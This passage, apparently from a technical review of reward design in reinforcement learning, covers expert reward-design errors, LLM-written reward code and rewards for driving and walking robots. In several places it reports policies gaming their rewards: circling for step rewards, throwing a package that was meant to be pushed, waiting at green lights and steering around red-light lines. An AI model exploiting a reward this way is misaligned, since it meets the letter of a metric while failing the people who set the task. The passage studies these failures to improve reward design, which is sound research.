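Booth and colleagues then asked 30 people from four American research universities to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings for the same task. They had an hour and could train as many agents as time allowed. Most were doctoral students, and seven were advanced undergraduates. "Expert" here means someone with research experience or a thorough course in reinforcement learning.

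All the available algorithms could learn from the task metric alone, but 97 per cent of the participants added shaping. They had some reason to, because participants whose agents ranked in the top ten for cumulative performance won a $10 bonus, and this measure favours fast learning.

The shaping often changed the task. With food and water on adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 submitted rewards had an optimal policy that scored as well as the true reward's. With food and water as far apart as possible, only 14 did. The other 16 (53 per cent) failed to encode the task, even though the participants knew that the positions would vary.

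Many participants also discarded a better reward than the one they submitted. Booth and colleagues retrained agents on every reward each person had tried, using standard versions of DDQN, PPO and A2C. They counted a person as overfitting if, with any of the three algorithms, an earlier reward beat the final one by at least 20,000 steps without hunger over 5,000 training episodes (an average of four per episode). Of the 22 people who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easy layout, 15 (68 per cent) overfitted by this definition.

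Participant P20 tried the reward [−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1] but later submitted [−5, 15, 5, 100]. With DDQN, the first reward produced 138,092 steps without hunger, about 28 per episode, and the submitted one produced 1,031, about one every five episodes. Divided by 100, the submitted reward is [−0.05, 0.15, 0.05, 1], so the two rewards have fairly similar proportions and differ mainly in scale. Scale doesn't change which policy is best, but it can disrupt the training of a neural network.

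The 68 per cent figure depends on a generous definition. If someone tried four rewards, their final choice was compared with three discarded ones under three algorithms, so it had nine chances to lose. The test also ignored the algorithm the person had tuned for. When Booth and colleagues averaged over the algorithms instead, the share fell to 46 per cent (11 of 24).

### Why the agent stays at the water

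Participant P25 explained their choice of reward aloud. Being neither hungry nor thirsty was the best state, so it got 1, and being both was the worst, so it got −1. P25 considered being free of thirst better than being free of hunger, so being only hungry got 0.3 and being only thirsty got −0.35. The optimal policy under this reward is to stand at the water and drink forever, even though each number looks sensible.

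On the 4 × 4 grid, the food can be nine steps from the water. An agent that stays at the water and drinks collects 0.3 per step. If it instead walks to the food and is lucky enough to arrive before it gets thirsty, it can expect to eat for nine steps, since it has a 0.1 chance of getting thirsty at each step. It must then walk back hungry and thirsty.

| Part of the trip | Steps | Reward per step | Total |
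|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to the food | 9 | 0.3 | 2.7 |
| Eat, not thirsty | 9 | 1.0 | 9.0 |
| Eat as thirst strikes | 1 | −0.35 | −0.35 |
| Walk back, hungry and thirsty | 9 | −1.0 | −9.0 |
| Drink | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Whole trip | 29 | 0.09 on average | 2.65 |
| Staying at the water instead | 29 | 0.3 | 8.7 |

The walk back cancels everything the agent gained by eating. Even this result depends on luck, because the agent has only a 39 per cent chance (0.9⁹) of reaching the food without getting thirsty. If it gets thirsty on the fifth step, it turns back without eating and collects −4.5 over 11 steps, compared with 3.3 for staying. Even if the agent could get thirsty during a drink, staying would average about 0.18 per step, twice the average of a trip that reaches the food.

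P25 had scored each state by how good it is to be in, without considering how long the agent could remain there. In the transcripts, 83 per cent of the experts reasoned this way at some point, and only 30 per cent mentioned that rewards add up over time. Booth and colleagues consider this reasoning the main cause of the invalid rewards. The same problem arises in the three-state example of Marklund and colleagues, where a small reward for the stepping stone, a state on the way to the goal, gave the agent a reason to stop there.

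P23 foresaw the trap, warning that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would keep the agent at the water, but still submitted [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0], which includes such a reward. Compared with staying, nine steps of eating under this reward gain 9 × 0.5 = 4.5, and each step of the walk back loses 0.55. From three steps away, the nearest the food can be, the walk loses 1.65 and the trip is worthwhile. From nine steps away, it loses 4.95 and the agent does better to stay. A designer who tested only the near layout would have missed the problem.

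P25's four numbers would have done little harm as potentials added to the task metric. Potential-based shaping rewards the discounted change in score from one state to the next, so with a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that stays at the water would get 0.99 × 0.3 − 0.3 = −0.003 per step. People seem to find it natural to score states, which is what a potential does.

All of this evidence comes from one toy task with a known metric and four adjustable numbers. A reward function for a car or a robot has many more terms, which leaves more room for such errors, but its designers have more than an hour and usually know the task far better. The study shows how easily the error arises but does not measure how often it remains in a finished product.

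### A score to guide the designer

A designer could catch some of these errors before training by checking whether the reward ranks sample behaviours as a person would. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* tested whether the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which measures that agreement, helps people choose between rewards for Hungry Thirsty. Eleven practitioners had a ranking of 12 sample episodes and compared pairs of rewards, many of which came from the thirty experts' sessions. They picked the reward that trained better agents 65 per cent of the time when they had only the rewards and the ranking, and 93 per cent when they also saw each reward's coefficient.

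That test was an easy one for the coefficient, because the researchers had ranked the episodes by the task metric itself. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* tested it on a harder problem. Eleven practitioners tuned the eight weights of the reward for Lunar Lander, a game in which a spacecraft must touch down between two flags. One of the researchers, acting as the domain expert, had watched 148 pairs of clips and chosen the better landing in each. All eleven participants saw the clips' returns under their current weights, and six also saw the coefficient. Agents trained on those six people's final rewards landed on the pad in 63 per cent of attempts, compared with 20 per cent for the other five. The six also reported a 30 per cent lower workload. With groups this small, the size of the effect is very uncertain.

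The coefficient did not save much labour. People who saw it adjusted the weights 44 times on average, and those who did not adjusted them 50 times. The researchers therefore turned the coefficient into something that a computer can maximise directly, by averaging

y · tanh(α(G₁ − G₂))

over all pairs of clips. G₁ and G₂ are the returns of the two clips, y is 1 if the person preferred the first and −1 otherwise, and α sets how sharply the function responds to a difference. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, keeps each pair's contribution between −1 and 1, so that a single wrong label can do only limited damage. Across Lunar Lander and two simulated robot tasks, the learned rewards did as well as or better than those from the usual training method for comparisons.

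### Reward code written by language models

Another way to save labour is to let a language model do the trial and error. The best-known system, Eureka (2023), gave GPT-4 a simulator's source code and a description of the task, and GPT-4 wrote several reward functions as code. Eureka trained a policy on each, summarised the training statistics in text and asked for improved versions. Its rewards beat those of human experts on 83 per cent of 29 simulated robot tasks, according to *Weights or Skills?* (2026), and *The End of Reward Engineering* (2026) puts the average improvement at 52 per cent. Researchers still use the loop as a baseline. *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026) ran a much smaller version with GPT-6 Astra.

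Outperforming human-designed rewards is a modest standard if people design rewards as badly as the thirty experts did. The search also offers no guarantee about the optimal policy. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) points out that Eureka's rewards are not potential-based, so a bad answer from the language model can change which policy is best. It proposes having the model score progress from 0 to 1 and using those scores as potentials in training.

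In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied how such rewards go wrong by having Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, write rewards for 13 tasks and training policies on them with PPO. In one task, DoorKey, an agent on an 8 × 8 grid must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. With the sparse reward alone, it succeeded in 2.3 per cent of episodes. With rewards that Haiku wrote in a single attempt, the average rose to 58.3 per cent, but some rewards worked almost perfectly and others hardly at all. The researchers trained policies on five of these rewards, using five random seeds for each, and attributed 96 per cent of the variation in success to the choice of reward, with an uncertainty range of 66 to 100 per cent.

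One of the most damaging faults was what they call reward flooding, in which small rewards at every step outweigh the reward for success. One of Haiku's functions gave 0.02 for each step forward. The agent walked in circles, like the bicycle, and completed the task in about 5 per cent of episodes. Other functions used the wrong numbers for actions or relied on data that the simulator does not provide.

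To repair such faults, Wang and colleagues trained each policy for a trial period of 500 episodes and applied simple rules to the results. For example, if the average reward was above 0.5 but the success rate was below 20 per cent, the program sent Haiku a warning of possible reward hacking and a request for a revision. After up to three rounds, success on DoorKey reached 97.6 per cent. On KeyCorridor, a harder task of the same kind, it rose from 31.2 to 86.7 per cent, compared with 29.2 per cent for a handwritten reward.

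The diagnosis accounts for only part of the improvement. When Haiku received the trial results without a description of typical faults, KeyCorridor success was 11.5 per cent. A fixed list of common faults, with no diagnosis of the specific reward, raised it to 70.7 per cent. Wang and colleagues then put that advice and a full description of the simulator into the first request and tested three language models.

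| Language model | Task | First attempt, full advice | After revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | DoorKey | 79.2% | 94.6% |
| Haiku 4.5 | KeyCorridor | 52.1% | 46.5% |
| Opus 5 | DoorKey | 91.1% | 99.9% |
| Opus 5 | KeyCorridor | 84.2% | 99.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DoorKey | 99.5% | 99.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | KeyCorridor | 62.7% | 77.9% |

Five of the six averages rose, but none of the changes was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. There was less to fix when a stronger model was given good instructions.

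Some tasks needed no extra reward. On LavaGap, where the agent must get past lava, agents trained with the sparse reward succeeded 64.4 per cent of the time, against 38.2 per cent with Haiku's first rewards and 54.4 per cent after revision. On FourRooms the sparse reward also had the highest average, ahead of both Haiku's rewards and the handwritten one.

The warnings could also do harm. Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, has no yes-or-no measure of success, so the program recorded a success rate of zero and warned of reward hacking in every round. In response, Haiku removed useful terms. The revised rewards led to an average score of 525, compared with 882 for the simulator's standard reward over the same total number of episodes. A different set of rules stopped the false warnings but did not improve the robot's performance.

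### Successful robots that threw the package

A policy can behave badly even when its success rate is measured correctly. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) trained simulated humanoid robots to carry out written instructions, such as to walk up to a package, stand behind it, keep contact and push it to a target. They ran Eureka's loop with GPT-5 in place of GPT-4. One of the resulting policies threw the package to the target instead of pushing it, which counted as a success on the benchmark.

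Eureka's summaries contain only statistics for each reward term, and these may look the same for a throw and a push. The Reward Design Agent also uses GPT-5 but shows it videos of the trained policy. GPT-5 splits the instruction into steps, scores each step in the video, explains what went wrong and rewrites the reward. To compare the methods, Lee and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate how well the policy in each video followed the instruction.

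| | Tabletop tasks: success | Tabletop tasks: followed instruction | Humanoid tasks: success | Humanoid tasks: followed instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward Design Agent | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.47 |

The two methods had similar results on the 12 tabletop tasks, which are short. On the four humanoid tasks, Eureka had the higher success rate but was much worse at following the instructions. With the benchmarks' handwritten rewards, fewer than a tenth of humanoid attempts succeeded.

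The new method at first produced a similar mistake. Its robot got the package to the target every time but pushed it with its torso, and its rating for following the instruction was only 0.30. GPT-5 detected weak hand contact in the video and found that the reward for forward motion outweighed the reward for contact. It then multiplied the forward reward by a measure of contact with both hands, so that pushing with the torso no longer earned any forward reward. This change replaced a sum with a product, as the Isaac Sim documentation does for the wheeled robot. After further revisions, the rating reached 0.68.

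The ratings somewhat favour the new method, because it selects rewards using a language model's assessment of the videos, and another language model gives the final ratings. Eureka never optimised for such assessments. The thrown package is visible in the video, however, so that evidence doesn't depend on the ratings.

The method also needs a lot of computation. Each humanoid task took five rounds of eight candidate rewards, or 40 training runs. Cutting the candidates to one per round lowered success on two test tasks from 1.00 to 0.20. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes one way to save computation, in which the language model periodically rewrites the weaker rewards and their policies restart from the best policy so far.

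More computation would not necessarily remove conflicts between terms. In the prompt printed in *RDA* (2026), the preprint of the same study, the researchers asked Eureka for a weighted sum of terms. The Reward Design Agent also builds its rewards this way, with one term for each step of the task. In a basketball task, where the robot had to catch a ball and throw it into a basket, Lee and colleagues consistently found that the reward for catching discouraged the robot from trying to throw.

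## One driving task, two rewards: many summed terms against route completion

More training data does not always settle conflicts between reward terms, like the one between catching and throwing. In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) used PPO to train driving policies on two rewards, an established sum of five terms and a new reward for progress along the route. When they enlarged the mini-batch, the set of recorded steps used for each network update, the policy trained on the sum almost stopped driving, while the one trained on route progress improved.

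The policies drove in the CARLA simulator on the longest6 v2 benchmark. Its 36 routes are 1 to 2 km long, and each contains 5 to 21 dangerous situations, with other traffic at up to 80 km/h. The task metric, called the driving score, is the percentage of the route completed multiplied by a factor that shrinks with each infraction. A perfect drive scores 100. The policies received a view from above with the true positions of cars, pedestrians and traffic lights, so they did not have to interpret camera images.

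### Roach's five terms

In *End-to-End Urban Driving by Imitating a Reinforcement Learning Coach*, Zhang, Liniger and colleagues (2021) trained a policy called Roach with a reward that summed five terms. They adapted the reward from an earlier system, and its general design became standard for reinforcement learning in CARLA.

| Term | Reward |
|---|---|
| Speed | 1, minus the gap between actual and desired speed divided by 6 m/s |
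| Position | −0.5 for each metre from the centre line of the route |
| Rotation | −1 for each radian (about 57 degrees) between the car's heading and the route |
| Steering | −0.1 if the steering command changes noticeably from the previous step |
| End of episode | −1 minus the speed in m/s for a collision or for running a red light or stop sign; −1 for straying 3.5 m from the route or standing still for 90 seconds |

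Hand-written rules set the desired speed, which is 6 m/s on a clear road and falls towards 0 as the car approaches a hazard, such as another vehicle or a red light. The speed, position and rotation terms would count as hints under the audit of driving rewards, because they prescribe a way of driving. No term in the sum measures whether the car reaches its destination.

Mistakes in the rules become mistakes in the reward. Zhang and colleagues reported that Roach slowed down for vehicles in neighbouring motorway lanes, because the rules had counted those vehicles as obstacles during training. It also tended to collide after right turns, where the hazard detector had a blind spot. They recommended a better detector or a less artificial speed term. Jaeger and colleagues found a similar problem with the route, which fixes in advance where the car must change lanes. If another vehicle is in the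 way, the car has to stop on the open road and wait. Roach often failed to stop, and crashed.

### Why waiting at a green light pays

Roach chooses an action ten times a second. The car gets 1 point per step for driving at 6 m/s along the middle of a clear road, and also for standing at a red light, where the desired and actual speeds are both 0. If the light turns green and the car stays put, the speed term drops to 1 − 6/6 = 0. The car loses no points, and when the light turns red it earns 1 point per step again.

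Traffic lights in CARLA are often red for a long time and green only briefly. Suppose that green lasts 5 seconds and red lasts 30. With Roach's discount factor of 0.99, a policy that stays stopped through every green light has a return of about 59, measured when the light turns green, while perfect driving on a clear road would return 100. But a policy early in training doesn't drive perfectly, and a crash at full speed carries a penalty of 7 points and ends the episode. With these figures, a policy that crashes more than about once every 16 seconds of driving gets a higher return by waiting. The 90-second limit on standing still hardly matters, because a reward 90 seconds (900 steps) away is discounted to about 0.01 per cent of its value.

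Jaeger and colleagues saw a policy wait at a green light after roughly 2 million training steps. In many runs the policy later stopped doing this, but even a fully trained policy slowed from 4 to 3 m/s as it approached a green light and sped up to 5 m/s once past it. Slowing down made it more likely to reach the light during the next red phase.

### Paying only for progress

The replacement reward at each step is

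r = RC × (p₁ × p₂ × …) − T

RC is the percentage of the route that the car completes in that step. Each p is a soft penalty, a factor between 0 and 1 that drops below 1 when the car breaks a rule it should normally keep. T is a terminal penalty, which is 1 if the episode ends because the car collides with something or runs a red light, and 0 otherwise.

On a 1 km route, a car travelling at 8 m/s covers 0.8 m in a step, or 0.08 per cent of the route, so it gets 0.08 points. If it would collide within a second on its current course, a factor of 0.5 reduces the reward to 0.04. If it is also 4 km/h over the speed limit, a second factor of 0.5 reduces it to 0.02.

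Because each part of the route counts only once, the car can collect at most 100 points. The bicycle could earn its bonus again on every loop, and Roach could earn the speed reward at every red light, but here a stationary car earns nothing. Waiting for the next red light only delays the remaining reward, which discounting makes worth less. Because discounting already favors arriving quickly, Jaeger and colleagues did not include a separate term for it.

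The car gets a small reward for every metre of the route it completes, so the new reward is not sparse. Without penalties, these rewards add up to the percentage of the route completed, much as undiscounted shaping rewards add up to the change in potential.

Multiplication also keeps soft penalties from making clumsy driving score lower than standing still. No factor is negative, so these penalties can cut the reward for progress to zero but not below it. Under Roach's sum, by contrast, a car moving at 3 m/s on a clear road gets 0.5 for its speed but loses 0.75 if it has drifted 1.5 m from the centre line. The total is −0.25, which is less than the 0 it would get for standing still in the right place.

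Factors also have drawbacks. If a policy can't avoid breaking a rule early in training, a factor of 0 for that rule would leave the policy nothing to learn from, so Jaeger and colleagues keep such factors above 0. *Beyond Policy Support* sets a floor of 0.1 for most of its factors for a similar reason. A factor also has no effect on a car that isn't moving, because there is no progress to reduce. In CARLA, the factors for discomfort and near-collisions therefore continue to apply for 500 steps, or 50 seconds, after each violation.

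A car that crashes loses 1 point and everything it could have earned on the rest of the route. Jaeger and colleagues kept the direct penalty small so that, early in training, it would not discourage the car from setting off. On a 1 km route, a car that gets more than 10 m before it crashes still earns more than a parked one, so the reward fails the audit's comparison of the two. A car that drives cleanly until it crashes halfway earns 50 − 1 = 49 points, while a car that never leaves earns 0. The driving score also ranks the crashed car higher, so the reward matches the metric, but neither ranks the two outcomes as passengers would.

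### The effect of mini-batch size

Before comparing rewards, Jaeger and colleagues looked for better training settings. With the original settings, Roach's reward led to a driving score of 22 ± 14 (standard deviation between training runs). With settings developed for Atari games and a small change in how the trained policy picks its actions, the score rose to 34 ± 7. Training time on a single GPU fell from 32 hours to 22.

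They then tried each reward with two mini-batch sizes. The scores are averages over five training runs, with three evaluations of each.

| Reward | Mini-batch of 256 | Mini-batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach's sum | 34 ± 7 | 2 ± 2 |
| Route completion | 21 ± 11 | 38 ± 3 |

With the small mini-batch, the simple reward scored 13 points lower than Roach's. Each reward did best at a different mini-batch size, and the gap between their best results, 38 against 34, could be due to chance with five runs each. The clear result is that Roach's reward collapsed at a mini-batch size of 1,024, where the simple reward did well.

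The collapse is surprising, because averaging over four times as many steps should halve the noise in each update. At the larger size, the policy trained on Roach's reward kept the car parked on many routes. A car parked in the right place gets the best possible position and rotation rewards and loses only some of the speed reward. By the end of training, the policy had begun to accelerate but had not learned to steer.

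Jaeger and colleagues suggest that larger mini-batches smooth the gradient and so make training more likely to get stuck in a local optimum. With smaller batches, random errors in the gradient would sometimes push the policy out of such an optimum. They present this as a hypothesis and did not test it separately, for instance by adding noise to the large-batch updates.

The policy may also have been slow to learn rather than stuck. To enlarge the mini-batch, the researchers collected four times as much data before each round of updates. If the total stayed at 10 million steps, the number of updates fell from about 156,000 to 39,000. Training with the simple reward still worked despite the same reduction, so the choice of reward does matter, but only a longer run could show whether the policy trained with Roach's reward would have caught up.

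### What the extra computation achieved

Large mini-batches affect the cost of training because they let a team spread the work over many machines. Each GPU runs its own simulators and computes an update from its own data, and the system averages the updates, so the combined mini-batch grows with the number of GPUs. If a reward works only with small mini-batches, extra GPUs are of little use.

Jaeger and colleagues ran 128 copies of the simulator and trained their final policy, CaRL, on 300 million steps with a mini-batch size of 16,384. Over three training runs, CaRL reached a driving score of 64 ± 2. Each run took a week on one server with eight A100 data-centre GPUs and 108 processor cores.

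A week on eight GPUs is about 1,340 GPU-hours, compared with 22 for a run of 10 million steps. Thirty times the data took about 60 times the GPU time, partly because simulator crashes roughly doubled the training time. The GPUs were not fully used because most of the work ran on CPUs, and Jaeger and colleagues think cheaper GPUs might be enough. At the speed of the single-GPU run, 300 million steps would have taken about four weeks. The simple reward made the much larger run worthwhile, though training still required a lot of computation.

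CaRL scored 42 points more than Roach with its original settings. The intermediate results show how much came from each group of changes.

| Version | Driving score |
|---|---|
| Roach's reward and original settings | 22 |
| Better training settings | 34 |
| Route-completion reward and mini-batch of 1,024 | 38 |
| Changes to the network and a wider view of the road | 31 |
| 300 million steps and mini-batch of 16,384 | 64 |

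The wider view made the task harder to learn in a short run, but according to Jaeger and colleagues it was important for scores above 50. Changing the reward and mini-batch directly added only 4 points. If Roach's reward does fail with large mini-batches, the new reward contributed more by making the last step possible. Jaeger and colleagues did not train an agent with Roach's reward on 300 million steps, so its score at that scale is unknown.

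PDM-Lite, a planner with hand-written rules, still did better, scoring 73. It has an unrealistic advantage because it receives the type and details of each dangerous situation and applies special rules to some of them. PDM-Lite completed every route, while CaRL completed 82 per cent of the distance and often missed motorway exits. CaRL drove 31 per cent faster on average.

### Eleven penalties and a survival bonus

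CaRL's reward has one source of points, but it also has six events that end the episode and five soft penalties. The episode ends if the car collides, leaves the road, runs a red light, runs a stop sign, takes a wrong turn or stands still for too long. The soft penalties cover driving outside the permitted lanes, distance from the lane centre, speeding, near-collisions and discomfort. The discomfort penalty combines six limits on acceleration and turning. The penalty for leaving the lane centre is the kind of hint that the audit warned about, but Jaeger and colleagues included it because the policy otherwise ignored lane markings and drove unnaturally.

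The comparison with Roach doesn't isolate the number of terms, because the new reward removed the hand-written desired speed, replaced addition with multiplication and capped the total all at once. The comparison also covered only one complex reward and one algorithm, PPO. Jaeger and colleagues warn that their reward may be harder to learn from with algorithms such as Q-learning, which rely more on predictions from one step to the next.

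The reward also needed a change for nuPlan, a second simulator built from recordings of real traffic. Episodes there last 15 seconds even if the car finishes its route earlier, and a car that had finished would have no reason to avoid a crash. The policies drove aggressively to make quick progress. Jaeger and colleagues therefore added a survival bonus:

r* = 0.4 × r + 0.6 × 100/150

The second part gives 0.4 points for each step the episode continues, whatever the car does, which adds up to 60 of the 100 available points over a full 150-step episode. This bonus happens to correct the ranking of the crash and the parked car. A parked car now gets 60 points, while one that crashes halfway through both the route and the episode gets about 50.

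Their best nuPlan results came from a reward that returned to summing terms. The simulator's metric includes a weighted sum of time to collision, progress, speed-limit compliance and comfort, and the reward used the same four terms and weights. With this change and twice as much training data, the score rose from 91.3 to 93.9 when other vehicles followed their recorded paths, and from 90.6 to 93.1 when they could react. The best rule-based planner, PDM-Closed, scored 92.8 and 92.1.

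In preliminary tests in CARLA, the same additive reward made driving worse. Jaeger and colleagues point out that a nuPlan episode begins with the car already moving at the human driver's speed, so the policy cannot settle into staying parked. This supports their view that a local optimum caused the problem in CARLA, though it does not show whether smoother gradients made the problem worse. It also suggests that a sum of terms can work well if training starts far enough from that optimum.

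### Later results with both kinds of reward

A follow-up, *PlanRL* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), seems at first to reverse the result. It kept Roach's five terms and training settings, but its policy chose an acceleration and a position in the lane, from which a separate planner computed a smooth path. On three tests based on older CARLA benchmarks, PlanRL's driving scores were 80, 95 and 88, compared with 75, 84 and 80 for Roach and 58, 62 and 40 for CaRL.

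Lim and colleagues caution that the comparison with CaRL is not fully fair. They used the published CaRL policy without retraining it, although it had learned with a different car model and simulator version. Its low scores may reflect these differences more than the reward. The comparison with Roach is more informative because it shows that a better way of controlling the car can raise the score by 5 to 11 points with the reward unchanged.

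Gigaflow is stronger evidence against a general rule. It learns by self-play, with copies of one policy controlling many cars in the same traffic. Its reward sums many terms, but the system draws most of the weights at random for each car and gives them to the policy as an input. One car's weights may put avoiding collisions above everything else, while another's mostly reward staying in its lane. At test time, the designer picks the weights that give the best driving. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) lists driving scores of 93, 99 and 92 for Gigaflow on three older CARLA benchmarks.

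So a long sum can work at very large scale, although it may need more data. Jaeger and colleagues note that Gigaflow trained on a trillion steps, while their own additive version for nuPlan reached a similar score on that benchmark (93.1 against 93.8) with a billion. The two needed similar amounts of computation in total because Gigaflow's simulator is much faster. Jaeger and colleagues suspect that Gigaflow needed more data partly because it learned to drive under many different weightings.

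Sisask and colleagues trained policies on a reward modelled on Gigaflow's and found a new loophole. Their simulator represents a red light as a line across the lane that enters the junction, and the penalty applies only if the car crosses that line. Some cars drove around it through the oncoming lane, which accounted for about 16 per cent of the 110 red-light violations the researchers inspected. Gigaflow rarely ran red lights, even though, as far as the researchers know, its lights and penalty worked in much the same way. A policy trained on a reward with a loophole therefore won't necessarily learn to exploit it.

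Other recent systems differ in their reward design. *TerraZero* (2026) sums many terms with random weights, as Gigaflow does. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) sums only three terms, +1 for reaching the goal, −1 for a collision and −1 for leaving the road, and trains for 20 billion steps with a mini-batch of 32,768. *CRAFT* (2026) borrows CaRL's terms for progress, safety and staying on the route. *Dreaming Across Towns* (2026) still sums about ten terms with fixed weights, including −500 for a collision and +200 for arriving.

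In *Driving Beyond Privilege*, Khanzada and Kwon (2025) compared a dense reward that sums many terms with a sparse reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise. They used DreamerV3, an algorithm that trains a world model to predict what will happen next and trains the policy on those predictions. They first trained a teacher on the dense reward. They then trained a student on the sparse reward alone, pushing its world model to resemble the teacher's without having the student copy the teacher's driving.

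On unfamiliar lane-following routes, the student's success rate was about 23 per cent higher than the teacher's in relative terms. On unfamiliar overtaking routes it was up to 27 times as high, so the teacher succeeded there in at most about 4 per cent of attempts. The students also outperformed policies trained from scratch on the sparse reward. The dense terms were therefore useful for learning how traffic behaves, even though they were a poor guide to what the car should do.

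## Walking and manipulating robots: fewer terms, or the same terms added later

Rewards for walking robots often have several times as many terms as Roach's reward for driving, which has five. A humanoid has to coordinate twenty or more joints without falling over, and many movements that work in a simulator would wear out or break a real machine. Designers usually handle both problems by adding terms. Some teams now leave most of these terms out, while others add them only after the robot has learned its task.

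### Twenty-three terms for walking

In *Shape Your Body*, Bohlinger and Peters (2026) trained policies for 50 simulated robots with two, four or six legs. Each robot has to follow speed and turning-rate commands, and all 50 share the same 23-term reward function.

| Purpose | Terms | What the terms reward or penalise |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking | 2 | Reward for matching the commanded speed and turning rate |
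| Staying upright | 2 | Small constant rewards for every step before a fall |
| Posture and steadiness | 6 | Penalties for bobbing, jolts, tilting, fast tilting, the wrong body height and joints far from the default pose |
| Limits and collisions | 3 | Penalties for joints beyond their range or near top speed, and for body parts that hit each other |
| Energy and effort | 4 | Penalties for joint speed, joint acceleration, torque and mechanical power |
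| Smoothness | 2 | Penalties for abrupt changes in the motor commands |
| Feet | 4 | Penalties for very short steps, for lifting both feet of a pair at once, for slipping and for hard landings |

Only the tracking terms measure the task. The speed term is

2 · exp(−(speed error)² / 0.25)

Perfect tracking earns 2, an error of 0.5 metres per second earns 0.74 and an error of 1 metre per second earns 0.04. The turning term has the same shape and a maximum of 1.

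The other 21 terms mostly describe how the robot should move. By the driving audit's standard, the penalties for power and collisions are goals, while the posture and foot terms are mainly hints. For example, *Multi-Domain Motion Embedding* (2025) explains that rewarding the time each foot spends in the air encourages a robot to step instead of shuffle.

Other recent rewards have a similar structure. *HORIZON* (2026) lists 14 terms for a legged robot, and *FORGE* (Ghansah, An and colleagues, 2026) uses 16 to train a humanoid to run, turn and hop. Designers have no general rules for choosing the terms, according to the survey *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives* (2024).

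### Why penalties can teach a robot to stand still

The 23-term reward shows how sensible penalties can hinder learning. If the command is to walk straight ahead at 0.5 m/s, a robot that stands still in its default pose earns 1.74 per step (0.74 for speed and 1 for turning) and incurs almost no penalties.

A robot that is just learning to walk might earn 90 per cent of both tracking rewards, or 2.7 per step. If its joints are typically 0.2 radians (11 degrees) away from the default pose, the penalty is 20 × 0.2² = 0.8. If its motor commands typically change by 0.4 units per step, the main smoothness penalty is 3 × 0.4² = 0.48. The robot then earns 2.7 − 0.8 − 0.48 = 1.42 per step, which is less than it would earn by standing still, even if it never falls.

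Standing still is only a local optimum, because a practised walker would move more smoothly and earn more than 1.74. But to learn to walk well, the robot first has to walk clumsily, which the full reward discourages.

Bohlinger and Peters reduce this problem by multiplying the penalties by a coefficient that rises from 0 to 1 as the policy improves. In the example, the clumsy walk earns more reward than standing still as long as the coefficient is below about 0.75. They also replace any negative total with 0 before adding one of the small constant rewards for staying upright. Without this step, a robot whose penalties exceeded its rewards could get a higher total by falling over at once, because a fall ends the episode and stops the penalties.

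*Controlling the Solo12 Quadruped Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tested penalties that increased gradually during training on a small four-legged robot. Without the gradual increase, training was slower, varied more between runs and reached a lower final reward. When rewarded only for tracking its commanded speed, the robot did so very well but performed badly on the penalty terms. The study trained only three policies per setup.

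### Humanoid walking in fifteen minutes

In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) used fewer reward terms and delayed the penalties. Reward functions for humanoid robots often have more than 20 terms, which they say makes tuning difficult and training brittle. They added a term only if they found it necessary and ended up with fewer than ten.

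The robot earns reward for matching the commanded speed and turning rate, for lifting its feet to a suitable height and for each step it stays upright. It incurs penalties for extreme joint positions, for feet that cross or point in different directions, for a leaning torso and for abrupt changes in its actions. The penalty weights grow as the training episodes get longer, so the penalties are small early on, when most episodes end in a quick fall, and count for more once the robot can stay on its feet.

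With this reward, a simulated humanoid learned to walk in 15 minutes on a single RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card. The simulator included rough ground and regular pushes, and varied friction, mass and other properties at random so that the policy would tolerate differences between the simulator and reality. The team then ran policies on two real humanoids, the Unitree G1 and the Booster T1, but did not report success rates for them.

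A reward with fewer terms also has far fewer combinations of weights to search. If one weight is fixed and three values are tried for each of the others, nine terms give 6,561 combinations and 23 terms give about 31 billion.

The short reward does not fully explain the speed, however, because Seo and colleagues also replaced PPO with FastSAC and FastTD3. Unlike PPO, these off-policy algorithms store past steps in a replay buffer and learn from them many times. With a nearly identical set of rewards, PPO was much slower, and it struggled when the simulator pushed the robot every one to three seconds. FastSAC had been unstable on humanoids until the team tuned its exploration, normalisation and other settings. Their experiments varied the algorithm and its settings but did not compare a short reward with a long one.

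Seo and colleagues also used methods outside the reward function to do what reward terms often do. They limited each action according to the robot's joint limits, whereas Bohlinger and Peters penalise joints that pass their limits. Seo and colleagues also added mirrored copies of the training data to encourage a symmetrical walk, and ended an episode whenever any part of the robot other than a foot touched the ground.

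### Experiments that add or remove terms

A few experiments change the terms while keeping the algorithm fixed. *Deriving Rewards for Reinforcement Learning from Symbolic Behaviour Descriptions of Bipedal Walking* (2023) trained a simulated two-legged robot with PPO, using one term that rewarded forward speed and another derived from a symbolic description of walking. Over 15 runs per setup, the two terms together produced the fastest learning and the longest walks. Either term alone reached similar distances only after much longer training, and learning from a sparse reward was also slow.

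*SSR* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a more specialised term on a humanoid that uses a camera to cross stairs, gaps and platforms. This foothold reward depends on how much of the sole has ground beneath it. While a foot is in the air, a network predicts where it will land, so the reward can guide the foot before it touches down. With the full system, the simulated robot completed nearly all trials even on the hardest stairs, where its 22 cm foot had a margin of only 3 cm.

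The two largest drops in success came from removing the foothold reward and from keeping it but removing the prediction. Without the prediction, the robot received the reward only on contact, and in this case that delay mattered about as much as losing the reward.

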